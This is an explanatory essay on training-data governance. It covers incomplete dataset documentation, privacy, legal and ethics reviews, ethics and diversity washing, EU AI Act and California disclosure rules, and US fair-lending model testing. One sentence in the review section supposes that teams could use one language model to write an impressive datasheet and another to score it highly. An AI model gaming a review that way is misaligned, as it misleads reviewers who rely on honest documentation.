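Documentation was much less complete on the websites where people download data. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites. The documentation for 95 of them described tasks people had already used the data for, but only two of the 100 listed unsuitable uses and one mentioned an ethics review. Of the 38 datasets about people, two included any information about consent. None of the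 100 had a published list of corrections.

The study first appeared at a 2023 conference, so practice may have changed, and it counted only information on the download page. All 50 datasets on two of the sites stated their licence, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face, the site with the most complete documentation overall. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the sites' own forms, since people tend to supply information when a form has a field for it. Sites could easily add a field for consent, which might lead more people to document it.

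Conferences have a similar influence but use it unevenly. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found that NeurIPS required a checklist and machine-readable descriptions for datasets in 2025, while ICML and ICLR, two conferences of similar standing, required no checklist or datasheet. The main computer vision conferences, whose field produced many of the disputed face datasets, didn't require them either.

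### Five reviews a dataset may meet

A datasheet's author records decisions about the dataset but usually can't stop a project, though reviewers sometimes can. Rules vary between companies and countries, so the table describes common arrangements.

| Review | What triggers it | What it examines | What it tends to miss | Whether it can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Using or sharing personal data | Whether policy permits the use | Whether the result is fair | Usually |
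| Legal | A new source, contract or release | Licences and the risk of a lawsuit | Harm that creates no liability | In practice, yes |
| University ethics board | Research on people | Consent and risk to participants | Public data and later uses | Yes |
| Company ethics board | Whatever the company decides | Often wider social effects | Projects that nobody refers to it | Only if executives gave it that power |
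| Conference ethics review | A concern about a submitted paper | Consent, privacy and likely misuse | Datasets that nobody submits | It can block the paper but not the data |

Strict privacy review can lead researchers to use data collected without consent. The creator of a public dataset of Amazon product reviews told Orr and Crawford that many people inside Amazon had contacted him with queries about it. He thought they were probably using it while they waited for permission to use the company's own data. If he is right, the privacy review protected customers' records but steered researchers towards product reviews whose authors had not agreed to this use. He called privacy and consent "real concerns" for scraped data, and said he might never have made the dataset if he had thought about them more.

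#### How lawyers changed two datasets

Legal review has the best-documented effect on datasets. When a team at Google built C4, the legal department let it publish only instructions for rebuilding the dataset from public sources, not the data itself. One of the creators told Orr and Crawford that Google also discouraged the team from cleaning and releasing public data, because the company did not want to be seen to judge some web pages better than others.

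This review protected Google but did not make the dataset fairer. The instructions still included the word filter that disproportionately removed African American English, and the reluctance to judge content may have discouraged the team from correcting it. Dodge and colleagues, working mainly at a non-profit laboratory, later rebuilt C4, measured what the filter had removed, and released a version without it. They could do this only because the instructions were public, so the lawyers' compromise was better than complete secrecy.

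Other creators told Orr and Crawford that lawyers had made them publish links to images instead of the images. This helps someone who deletes a photograph, since new users of the dataset can no longer download it. But broken links can upset the balance between groups in the dataset.

#### Why scraped data escapes the ethics board

In the United States, the federal rules for university ethics boards cover research in which someone interacts with living people or uses private information that identifies them. A board can demand changes to such a study or forbid it. A photograph on a public web page is often not "private" in this sense, so a team can collect a million of them with only limited review or none. For *Building Better Datasets*, by contrast, Orr and Crawford (2024) obtained a review board's approval before interviewing 18 adults about their work.

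Under the rules, boards also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could therefore examine the voice assistant's consent form closely without asking whether the recordings might help someone build a tool that guesses ethnicity. These rules developed mainly to protect study participants, but a face recognition system can harm people who took no part in the study.

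A company ethics board could fill this gap, since it can consider public data and later uses. But it can review only the datasets referred to it, and a project manager who chooses what to refer has an obvious reason to decide that a routine scrape isn't worth the board's time. The company can remove that discretion by requiring review of every dataset that meets a fixed criterion, such as containing faces or voices.

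### Reviewing early, and with what power

A review before collection can change the plan at little cost, but acting on the same objection at launch may cost more than the team can pay. Suppose a lawyer discovers at launch that the voice assistant's consent form didn't mention commercial use. The team asks all 1,573 speakers for new permission, and 70% of group A and half of group B agree. That leaves 951 hours from group A and 107 from group B. On the learning curve in the earlier budget example, group B's error rate rises from 8.0% to 9.8%, so the product no longer meets the company's limit. Replacing the lost hours would cost about $36,450. A lawyer who read the form before recruitment could have corrected it in an afternoon.

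The manager will probably look for a way to keep the recordings. A reviewer who arrives this late has to object when the money is already spent, there is a deadline to meet and colleagues want to go home.

Early reviewers can't catch every problem, though, because some can be discovered only by examining the finished data. The team that made the furniture-assembly videos planned carefully for variety. They filmed in five settings, with different furniture in each, so that a model couldn't guess the action from the background. But most of the people they filmed were students from their own computer science department, and only a quarter were women. According to Orr and Crawford, an existing program for detecting body positions performed worse on the women than on the men. The team suspected that clothing, including headscarves worn by some participants, was partly responsible.

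A project is worth reviewing both before data collection and before release, with the stricter review first. The first reviewer should be able to block a project that has a bad consent form or sets no minimum for group B. A second reviewer can then compare the finished dataset with the plan and require a correction or a clear warning.

A review that can block a dataset is more reliable than one that can only advise, for much the same reasons as with responsible AI teams. But reviewers tend to have the power to block only where there is legal risk. The lawyers who could stop C4 were protecting Google's interests, and Orr and Crawford report that corporate lawyers rarely examined a dataset's details. A practical remedy is to add questions about consent and representation to an approval that teams already need. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study cared a great deal about permission,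 and the researchers expect people would put more effort into documentation if it sped up approval.

### How a review turns into form-filling

Authors may have good reason to tell reviewers as little as possible. A dataset creator told Orr and Crawford that if you describe your dataset's limitations honestly, "you are going to get rejected more often", because reviewers copy those limitations into their objections. An author who notices that group B contains only nine older speakers risks rejection by reporting it, and may instead write only that the speakers are diverse.

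People treat publication as a sign that someone has checked the data. The creators of TweetEval, a collection of existing language datasets, did not check most of its contents for bias because the datasets had already been published. Orr and Crawford call this "peer-washing". A fault can pass through several projects this way because each team relies on a review that did not cover it.

Winata and colleagues also blame the forms. Conference checklists often allow only "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and reviewers lack the time or guidance to interpret vague answers. They propose scoring datasets on ten aspects of quality, with help from a language model. A scoring guide would make reviews more consistent, but an automated review would still be based mainly on what the dataset's creators wrote. A team could use one language model to write an impressive datasheet and another to score it highly,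 without anyone contacting a speaker.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Three of the raters working with Bhardwaj and colleagues judged how one dataset's creators had dealt with ethics. They read the same statements about possible harm but expected different things of them, so one gave full marks, one partial marks and one none. The researchers revised their guidance several times, and disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last round, which covered five datasets. Some of that improvement came from practice and discussion, which a conference reviewer working alone doesn't get.

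An organisation can find out whether its reviews work by looking at what they changed. If a company completed 200 reviews last year and none led to a new consent form, a delay or another week of recruitment, the reviews were probably a formality. It can also check when the documents were written, because a datasheet written in one afternoon, the day before release, can't have influenced the choice of speakers. For a more direct test, the company could submit a plan with a deliberate fault, such as a consent form with a missing page, and see whether the reviewer notices.

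### Who answers for a dataset after release

Many of the 18 dataset creators Orr and Crawford interviewed described feeling that the data was no longer theirs to look after once other people started using it. They left legal questions to their employers' lawyers and questions about use to the people who downloaded the data. A creator at Common Crawl said there was "no practical way to enforce our terms of use". A creator of C4 recalled that in their team of nine, "none of us was the dataset person".

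The creators did care. The same C4 creator said the team had built something that "feels kind of bad and wrong in certain ways". Others acknowledged that they had made the decisions themselves, even while describing lawyers and users as responsible. The creators had agreed to be interviewed about their work and could choose to be named, so some may have presented themselves as more thoughtful than they were at the time. But people trying to look good would be unlikely to volunteer that nobody owned the dataset, so that part of their account is more believable.

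The creators can reasonably disclaim some responsibility for how others use a dataset, since someone who releases recordings for speech recognition can't monitor every company that downloads them. They have a much weaker case for disclaiming responsibility for its contents, because users can't add speakers who weren't recorded or obtain consent that the creators didn't seek. They can't leave corrections to users either, because only the creator, or an organisation that takes over the dataset, can issue a new official version.

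The first difficulty for dataset creators is finding their users. Creators told Zhao and colleagues that they relied on citations, but researchers may cite a dataset because they trained a model on it or merely because they liked the idea. Companies often don't cite the datasets they use. Requiring users to register, as with Sony's face dataset, solves much of this problem, but it makes the data less open, and many creators consider openness part of fairness. For recordings of people's voices, a name and an email address seem little to ask of users.

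People who find errors in a dataset need a way to report them. Only 30 of the 100 datasets that Rondina and colleagues checked gave contact details for the owner, and none explained what happened to older versions. A speaker who found that their recording had the wrong transcript would often not have known whom to contact, and a developer could not tell whether last year's copy contained an error that someone had since fixed.

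Withdrawing a dataset is harder still, because its makers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In December 2023, outside researchers reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of links to more than five billion images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Its makers took it offline and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but the earlier copies remained out of their control. One of the creators had told Orr and Crawford in 2022 that such datasets were only "good enough". Some creators also believed that harmful content would have little effect in a large enough dataset. That may be true of a model's average accuracy, but the size of the dataset does not lessen the harm to a child in one of the images.

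The voice assistant team can settle most of this before release by naming a person, a budget and an end date. The duty should belong to the company rather than the data manager, who may leave. When the funding ends, the company can transfer the recordings to an archive that accepts the same duties, or stop distributing them.

### Ethics washing and diversity-washing

A company could adopt all of these documents and reviews merely for show, a practice known as ethics washing. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused industry of this in 2019, after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He complained that industry cultivates ethical debate to buy time, distract the public and delay regulation, and that the group had softened its list of uses that should never be allowed. Ben Wagner had argued in 2018 that companies were offering ethics as an alternative to regulation. Both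 were writing about AI policy in general, but the criticism would also apply to a company that publicises a datasheet template without requiring anyone to fill it in.

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the narrower term "diversity-washing" for a superficial fix that appears to answer valid criticism of whom a dataset represents. Their main concern is synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real examples. One of them had used a commercial tool to create faces for testing face recognition, and set it to vary race at random. The resulting dataset had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at first glance, but most of the faces were white, and the tool had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

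Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which has 100,000 artificial faces based on scans of 511 people. Only 30 of the scans show Black men, and fewer show women from several other groups. If the faces follow the same proportions, about 5,900 of them represent Black men. A count of images would not show that the underlying features of those faces all derive from the same 30 people, while the software supplies the hair, expressions and clothes.

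Synthetic faces can also obscure consent. If a company copies a person's photograph, that person can at least find it and complain. Whitney and Norman warn that once a generator has turned the photograph into thousands of new faces, it is very hard to trace those faces back to someone who never agreed. They don't reject synthetic data altogether. A generator built from scans of consenting people would avoid much of this problem.

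Defenders of imperfect programmes reply that staff can still cite them when making a case. An engineer who wants another month to record group B is more likely to get it if the company has publicly promised to report error rates for each dialect. One participant interviewed by Heger and colleagues thought the datasheet's questions could make data owners aware of responsible AI, and another hoped datasheets would make engineers less afraid of accidentally breaking a rule.

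The reply is convincing when the promise is specific. The engineer can hold a manager to a promise to publish each dialect's error rate, because everyone can see whether the company kept it, but not to a statement that the company "values inclusive data". Broken promises can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission has accused companies of deception for violating their own privacy policies. But if a programme has existed for years and there is no example of a decision it changed, the critics' description is fair, even if its staff are sincere.

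### Checking a claim that a dataset is diverse

If a vendor offers "1,573 hours of diverse American speech", a buyer, journalist or advocacy group can test this claim without access to the audio, starting by asking what the vendor means by "diverse".

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets, published up to September 2022, whose creators presented them as more diverse. "Diverse" referred to ethnicity in some and to weather, verbs or styles of dress in others. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that it is still not always clear which definition a paper uses. A vendor that calls its dataset diverse might mean many accents, many topics or many kinds of microphone, and the claim can't be checked unless the vendor says which.

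Gini diversity, a common measure, is the chance that two items picked at random belong to different categories. A dataset split equally between groups A and B scores 0.5, while one with equal amounts of ten mainstream accents scores 0.9 even if it contains nobody from group B. The buyer should therefore ask for the number of speakers and hours in each group, and how the vendor assigned people to groups. Hours alone can mislead, because 214 hours from five people would cover very little of a dialect. Zhao and colleagues found that even basic facts were often missing, with 13 of the 21 datasets sampled from the real world not fully reporting where, when and by whom the data was collected.

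To check consent, the buyer should ask to see the consent form. In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, and distinguished a plain statement, such as "Speakers took part voluntarily", from one with evidence, such as a copy of the message that speakers received. Only a few of the datasets had documentation of consent or privacy, and it was more likely when the makers had dealt with contributors directly or through crowdsourcing than when they had scraped the data. Missing documentation doesn't prove that nobody asked for consent, but a vendor that did ask has the forms and can show one with the name removed. If the voices are synthetic, the buyer needs the same evidence for the recordings used to create them.

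Finally, the buyer should ask what the vendor changed because of its concern for diversity. A good answer might be that in week five the vendor counted only 33 hours of recordings from group B, so it raised the pay and hired a recruiter who spoke the dialect. The vendor should be able to produce the count, the new pay rate and the error rates before and after the change. If it can produce only a policy and a photograph of speakers, the buyer should assume that the recordings came from whoever was easiest to reach.

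## Complying with law and supervision

Laws can stop a vendor from refusing to show its consent forms, and a company from dropping its own promise about group B when a new manager arrives. Some laws require companies to publish facts about their training data. Others require them to change the data, for example by recording more people from a neglected group. A company can often meet a disclosure requirement by accurately describing a poor dataset. If the voice assistant team had only two hours of group B's speech, it could comply by publishing that figure.

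### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | Covers | Main duty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems in the EU | Change: use representative data and reduce bias | Not until December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models in the EU | Disclose: publish a summary of training content | Yes, for models released since 2 August 2025 |
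| Assembly Bill 2013 | Generative AI offered in California | Disclose: post a summary of training datasets | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| GDPR | Personal data in the EU | Change: have a legal basis, correct errors and honour valid deletion requests | Yes, since 2018 |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets the most direct requirements for a dataset's contents. Data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the people and setting the system is intended for. Providers must examine where the data came from, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

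An ordinary voice assistant is not high-risk, but a tool that scores job interviews would be. Suppose the company also sells its speech recogniser as part of such a tool. The company has 1,573 hours of speech, and 5% of the people interviewed belong to group B. A lawyer who thinks "representative" means matching the population would accept 79 hours from group B. The group's error rate would then be 10.8%, based on the learning curve in the earlier budget example. An engineer who wants to cut it to 8% would ask for 214 hours. The lawyer's reading fits the word "representative", but the separate duty to reduce bias favours the engineer's figure.

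Technical standards could settle such questions, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites this delay as one reason for amending the Act. Another is that member states were slow to set up the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

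The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses covered by the earlier date, and warns companies against treating the change as a general pause. The delay may also have a lasting effect on training data, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that releases its interview tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it with 79 hours of group B's speech in the training data.

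The amendment also widened the exception for using sensitive demographic data to detect bias. The exception now covers ordinary systems such as the voice assistant, but the amendment doesn't require their makers to look for bias.

#### Two duties to disclose

Makers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, already have to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers the types of data and their main sources, including large public datasets, licensed material, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, most companies must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Makers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

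California's law covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data that addresses 12 points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when they collected the data, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes personal information. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court just before it took effect, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets.

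Neither law requires a company to report how many speakers of each dialect it recorded, or whether they agreed to have their speech used to train a model. A developer could scrape recordings of a million people, list the websites and comply with both laws. The summaries are still useful to outsiders. A podcaster who finds their own domain on a list can complain, and a journalist can ask why a company that advertises its support for minority dialects took nearly all its speech data from a few large sites.

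Lawmakers could make these duties more effective by requiring developers to answer a question about consent. Developers would then probably document consent more often, as Rondina and colleagues' comparison of dataset websites suggests. A false answer would also be easier to punish than a vague statement about responsible sourcing.

### Applying European rules inside a company

Practitioners find it hard to turn such rules into daily work. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten did technical or data work in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four worked in legal and compliance roles in the audit industry. Participants described their own projects. They also discussed invented cases, such as a dataset of unclear origin, so that they could speak frankly without accusing their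 employers.

Most participants knew the GDPR well, but their knowledge of the AI Act was much patchier. They also lacked a shared vocabulary. Lawyers took "accuracy" to mean that a person's record was correct, while engineers thought about statistical patterns in processed data. In the voice assistant dataset, a transcript that changes "She happy" to "She is happy" misrecords what someone said, but a program that checks for unusual values may not flag it.

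Many problems came from dividing the work among teams. One participant said that by the time data arrived, "no one really knows who validated what". Another joked that tracing a dataset from its source to the finished model would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. At one company, the data team thought lawyers were reviewing certain procedures, while the lawyers thought the data team was controlling those procedures.

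Deletion requests exposed this lack of coordination. An engineer could remove a person's record from the main table, but traces remained in old training sets and in values calculated from the record. Retraining could be too expensive or impossible. A company that promises speakers they can withdraw therefore needs to know where every copy and extract has gone, which is much cheaper to record from the start than to reconstruct later.

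Participants also struggled when a model worked well on average but badly for one group. A fix might require new data, and teams rarely had a clear standard for deciding when the result was good enough. "It becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision", one said. Several said they would block a promising dataset of unclear origin until someone established a lawful basis for using it. One admitted they might run experiments with it anyway.

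Audits prompted much of the compliance work. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained technical work in plain language. Another participant's team drew diagrams of where its data came from only after something went wrong. Once they had legal approval, some teams felt free to do as they liked until the next major review. But even a small change, such as adding a data source, could bring new legal duties, and the teams' software recorded the change without showing its legal consequences.

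Wang and Groth recruited through professional networks and events, and selected people with some compliance experience. Six of the 14 interviewees worked at organisations with more than 10,000 people. The interviews are good evidence of how these obstacles arise, but can't show how many companies face them. Companies with no compliance staff may well have more difficulty.

#### Fear of breaking an unclear law

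One participant feared that a large GDPR fine would bankrupt their company. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €60 million, 4% is €2.4 million, so the limit is €20 million, a third of its turnover. Authorities must keep fines proportionate, which makes the maximum unlikely, but a manager who can't tell whether a practice is lawful may still think about the worst case.

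This fear can make people careful with personal data, but it can also lead a team to avoid useful work, especially when the law seems to forbid an action more clearly than it forbids the harm from doing nothing. The voice assistant team might decide not to record anyone's dialect because it is unsure of the rules, which would leave it unable to count group B. To prevent this, a company should give its builders a named lawyer who answers specific questions within a few days, and keep the answers for the next project.

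### How fair lending works in practice

US lenders have faced anti-discrimination rules for about 50 years, and have used statistical models for most of that time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first detailed account of how lenders test these models for discrimination. It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and people from outside firms such as vendors. They came from dozens of organisations, but none worked for a smaller financial institution or a state regulator, and some may have presented their employers in a good light. The interviews took place before the federal government formally weakened the rules.

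#### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An example is a lender requiring a higher credit score from Black applicants than from white applicants. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't mention race or sex has unequal effects that the lender can't justify by a legitimate business need.

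Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has lived at their current address for less than three years. It approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The lender may be able to justify the rule if it helps predict repayment. But if on-time rent payment predicts repayment almost as well, and a model using it instead would approve 58% and 51%, a ratio of 0.88, that model is a less discriminatory alternative. The lender would need a good reason not to use it.

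Someone has to compare approval rates by race to find such a model. Many lenders fear that letting the model's developers use racial data would itself count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law, but it has greatly affected how lenders organise the work.

#### Examinations matter more than lawsuits

Every participant at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a designated fair-lending unit, and nearly all thought they had to test models for discrimination. Lenders usually started by rating a model's risk, which was higher if its output directly affected customers. Reviewers then looked for inputs that could stand in for race or another protected characteristic. Some kept a red list of forbidden inputs, a yellow list of inputs that needed more analysis and a green list of inputs with a clear connection to creditworthiness. The riskiest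 models, such as those that approved or priced loans, also went through a full disparate-impact test.

Participants mainly attributed this work to supervision, in which a regulator routinely inspects firms whether or not anyone has complained. Regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can send examiners to a lender, direct it to correct problems, and begin formal enforcement if it does not. Employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on individual complaints. One lawyer at a lender said that avoiding "an unpleasant fair lending exam" motivated the search for fairer models more than the risk of a lawsuit did. A participant who knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there and thought insurers would test only if the law required it.

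This seems plausible because rejected applicants rarely learn how a lender treated other people and may not know they have grounds to sue, while an examiner can compare thousands of applications. Also, if participants had been motivated mainly by their own values or their employers', they would have had little reason to credit examiners. But these are accounts of motivation, and Black and colleagues did not measure whether examinations narrowed racial gaps in lending.

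Examinations also influenced which groups lenders tested. Most tests covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics. An engineer said firms had little interest in going further because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing". The CFPB had published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, which gave lenders an accepted method, but they had no comparable method for characteristics such as disability.

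#### Business units can overrule the tests

The fair-lending unit usually advised, and a business executive decided whether to adopt a fairer model. An executive could reject the advice and accept the legal risk. Executives also had the final say on how much predictive performance the company would give up, and the limit on that loss was nearly always improvised. Some companies accepted no loss at all. One participant described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure because the original scored 0.50.

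The same participant pointed out that companies often let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A company that accepts such a loss as a model ages would find it hard to argue that a smaller loss is too much when accepting it would give more Black applicants a loan. Before testing, the company could decide to apply the same tolerance in both cases.

Companies also differed in how thoroughly they searched for alternatives. Many removed one input at a time and retrained the model. They could tell an examiner that they had searched, but several participants considered this method inadequate for complex systems. A few companies built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

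#### Modellers who could not see the results

To avoid disparate treatment, many lenders separated the people who built a model from those who tested it. Only the testers had demographic data. At some companies, modellers could not see the test results, so they might learn that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One engineer left a job partly because of this arrangement.

Having a separate team test for disparate impact may have worked when models were small and easy to rebuild, but participants described it as slow and wasteful for larger ones. Some companies had begun to let modelling teams run the test themselves, but only after they had finished their best model and ended that stage of the work. Another company gave modellers an automatic estimate of bias without showing them anyone's race. It limited how often they could use the estimator, because someone who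 ran it 150 times with slightly different models might be able to work out the hidden demographic information.

### Which lessons carry over to datasets

The interviews are about credit models, which learn largely from records that lenders already hold. A company that builds a speech dataset has to find people, ask their permission and pay them. Black and colleagues did not study those tasks, so applying their findings to dataset production requires some inference.

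The finding about routine inspection seems the most transferable. A customer whose speech assistant keeps failing can't tell whether the company recorded 79 hours of their dialect or 214, just as a rejected borrower can't see other people's applications. The incentives are probably similar too. Recording the missing 94 hours in the earlier example would cost $14,100. If the company sees a one-in-2,000 chance of a $20 million lawsuit over the gap, the expected cost of leaving it is $10,000, so a manager who considers only money won't record the missing speech. If an examiner has an even chance of checking the dataset and ordering a $40,000 repair, the expected cost rises to $20,000, which is more than the recording would cost. These invented figures illustrate why a likely inspection with a modest penalty can have more effect than an unlikely lawsuit with a large one.

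Examiners' habits will probably also influence which groups dataset builders count. If examiners check only race and sex, builders may neglect dialect, age and disability.

The separation between modellers and testers would work badly for data collection, because recruiters have to know who belongs to group B to find them. A company could still keep individual speakers' demographic data from its model developers, but it should give the collection team the error rate for each group. If it told the team only to "improve the data", the recruiters might spend another month recording group A.

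Lending law also covers institutions that provide credit but not the companies that sell them credit scores. A similar gap would be serious for datasets, because training data often comes from vendors and their subcontractors. If regulators inspected only the company with the finished product, they could miss how its suppliers recruited speakers and paid transcribers. The amended AI Act partly addresses this. A supplier of services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and help it will give the provider, although most free and open-source components are exempt. A labelling service would probably count as a supplier, but the provider still has to ask it for useful information, such as payslips and consent forms.

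No regulator routinely examines speech datasets the way the CFPB examined lenders. The closest European body is the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models and some systems built on them. It can request information, inspect premises and impose fines. These powers would support something like supervision, but examiners are useful only if they visit often enough for companies to expect them. How often they visit will depend on the Office's staff and priorities.

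### US federal policy since 2022

In October 2022, the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for data that represents the communities where a system will operate, and for checks on whether historical and social conditions had biased that data. Few of the 47 practitioners in the survey by Cunningham and colleagues knew the Blueprint's protections well, but 44 considered an AI Bill of Rights at least moderately important for preventing discrimination. Supporters in the focus group mentioned privacy and harm from deepfakes. Some survey respondents doubted that a government scheme would work, and one thought that rules would drive people who disagreed with them underground.

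President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies more specific instructions on AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and federal policy then changed direction on discrimination and the content of AI systems.

#### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires large language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation as part of the problem.

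The order's supporters have a reasonable point about accuracy. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A government employee who asks for a historical image should get an accurate one, and the public has an interest in not paying for a tool that distorts facts to satisfy a political preference.

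Critics object that no agreed test for ideological neutrality exists, so officials could use the rule against answers they dislike. They also fear that companies will abandon legitimate work on bias to protect their contracts. The order concerns a model's output, but a cautious developer might decide that balancing groups in the training data looks political too. For speech, that would be a mistake, because recording more speech from group B makes transcripts more accurate and is hard to describe as distorting the truth.

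In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance telling agencies to write the requirements into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of a model's training and known risks. The office discouraged agencies from demanding highly sensitive technical information. A company can therefore meet much of the requirement through disclosure, and can change a model's answers through later training or standing instructions without changing the original dataset.

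Little public evidence shows whether the order has changed any training data. Apple's subcontractor reportedly revised its guidelines on race and diversity in March 2025, four months before the order, so the order cannot have caused that change. Comparing a developer's labelling instructions and data filters from before and after July 2025 would be a better test, but companies rarely publish either.

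#### Weaker rules on disparate impact

Black and colleagues describe a memo in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. This largely ended its reviews of disparate impact, which usually begin with statistics. An executive order in April 2025 then suggested that liability for disparate impact violates the Constitution. The CFPB later removed this liability from its regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, one of the two main laws against discrimination in lending.

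Supporters of this change argue that unequal results do not prove unfair treatment, and that fear of liability pushes companies to make decisions with race in mind. The second concern has some basis, since lenders set up elaborate restrictions on racial data because they feared that obeying one rule might mean breaking the other. Critics reply that intent is very hard to prove, particularly when a model has learned a harmful pattern that nobody chose. For example, a rule that covered only deliberate discrimination would probably not apply to an interview-scoring tool that misunderstood group B more than twice as often as group A without anyone at the company wanting it to.

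Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. The CFPB's rule does not settle what the Act prohibits, so private lawsuits may continue. But participants in the study said lawsuits motivated them less than examinations did, so the loss of examinations may matter more than the remaining legal risk. Nobody has yet shown how many fair-lending units have shrunk as a result.

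A lender that stops testing also takes a risk. People generally have five years to sue under the Act, and a new administration could resume examinations within that time. Because the demand for testing was at officials' discretion, one group could increase it and another could drop it. A duty written into a statute is harder to remove, though regulators still decide how vigorously to enforce it.

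### Substance or paperwork

Much of what regulation produces is paperwork. When a lender wanted to use a model that had a disparate impact, its staff often wrote a memo for the regulator describing the model, the test results and the reasons for not choosing a fairer model. An engineer told Black and colleagues that demonstrating that a company is trying is very different from actually wanting to find a better model. At one bank, staff often skipped statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data, because they were confident they could defend it as common practice.

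Yet the participants' accounts suggest that regulation changed some models. Reviewers barred inputs that could stand in for race, and a few companies searched widely and found fairer alternatives. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners in many companies cite current or expected laws to get funding for responsible AI work, especially where a legal department already has influence. Of the studies they reviewed, four compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four, while the ranking of fairness varied. Strong privacy laws are a likely reason, although such rankings can't prove it.

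The law seems most effective at getting companies to assign people to a problem and ask questions about it. It is less reliable at getting them to make sacrifices when the answers are unwelcome. Requiring them to publish audits may not be enough either. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and according to Black and colleagues, researchers have been looking for weaknesses that might explain the law's poor results.

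More precise rules would help, but they have drawbacks. Several fair-lending practitioners wanted regulators to specify how much loss of performance is acceptable, which would end many internal arguments. Others had used the lack of detail in the rules to try better methods. If regulators had prescribed the old practice of removing one input at a time, companies might have felt safer using it long after it stopped working well.

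It would make sense for a regulator to specify the result and the evidence it requires, but leave the method open. For the interview-scoring tool, it could require an error rate for each dialect common among applicants, measured on speakers the developer did not choose. An examiner could then ask for the weekly recording counts, read 20 consent forms and have someone who speaks group B's dialect check 20 transcripts. These checks would take about a day, and a company that had recorded only two hours of the dialect would be unlikely to pass them, even with a well-written 200-page report.
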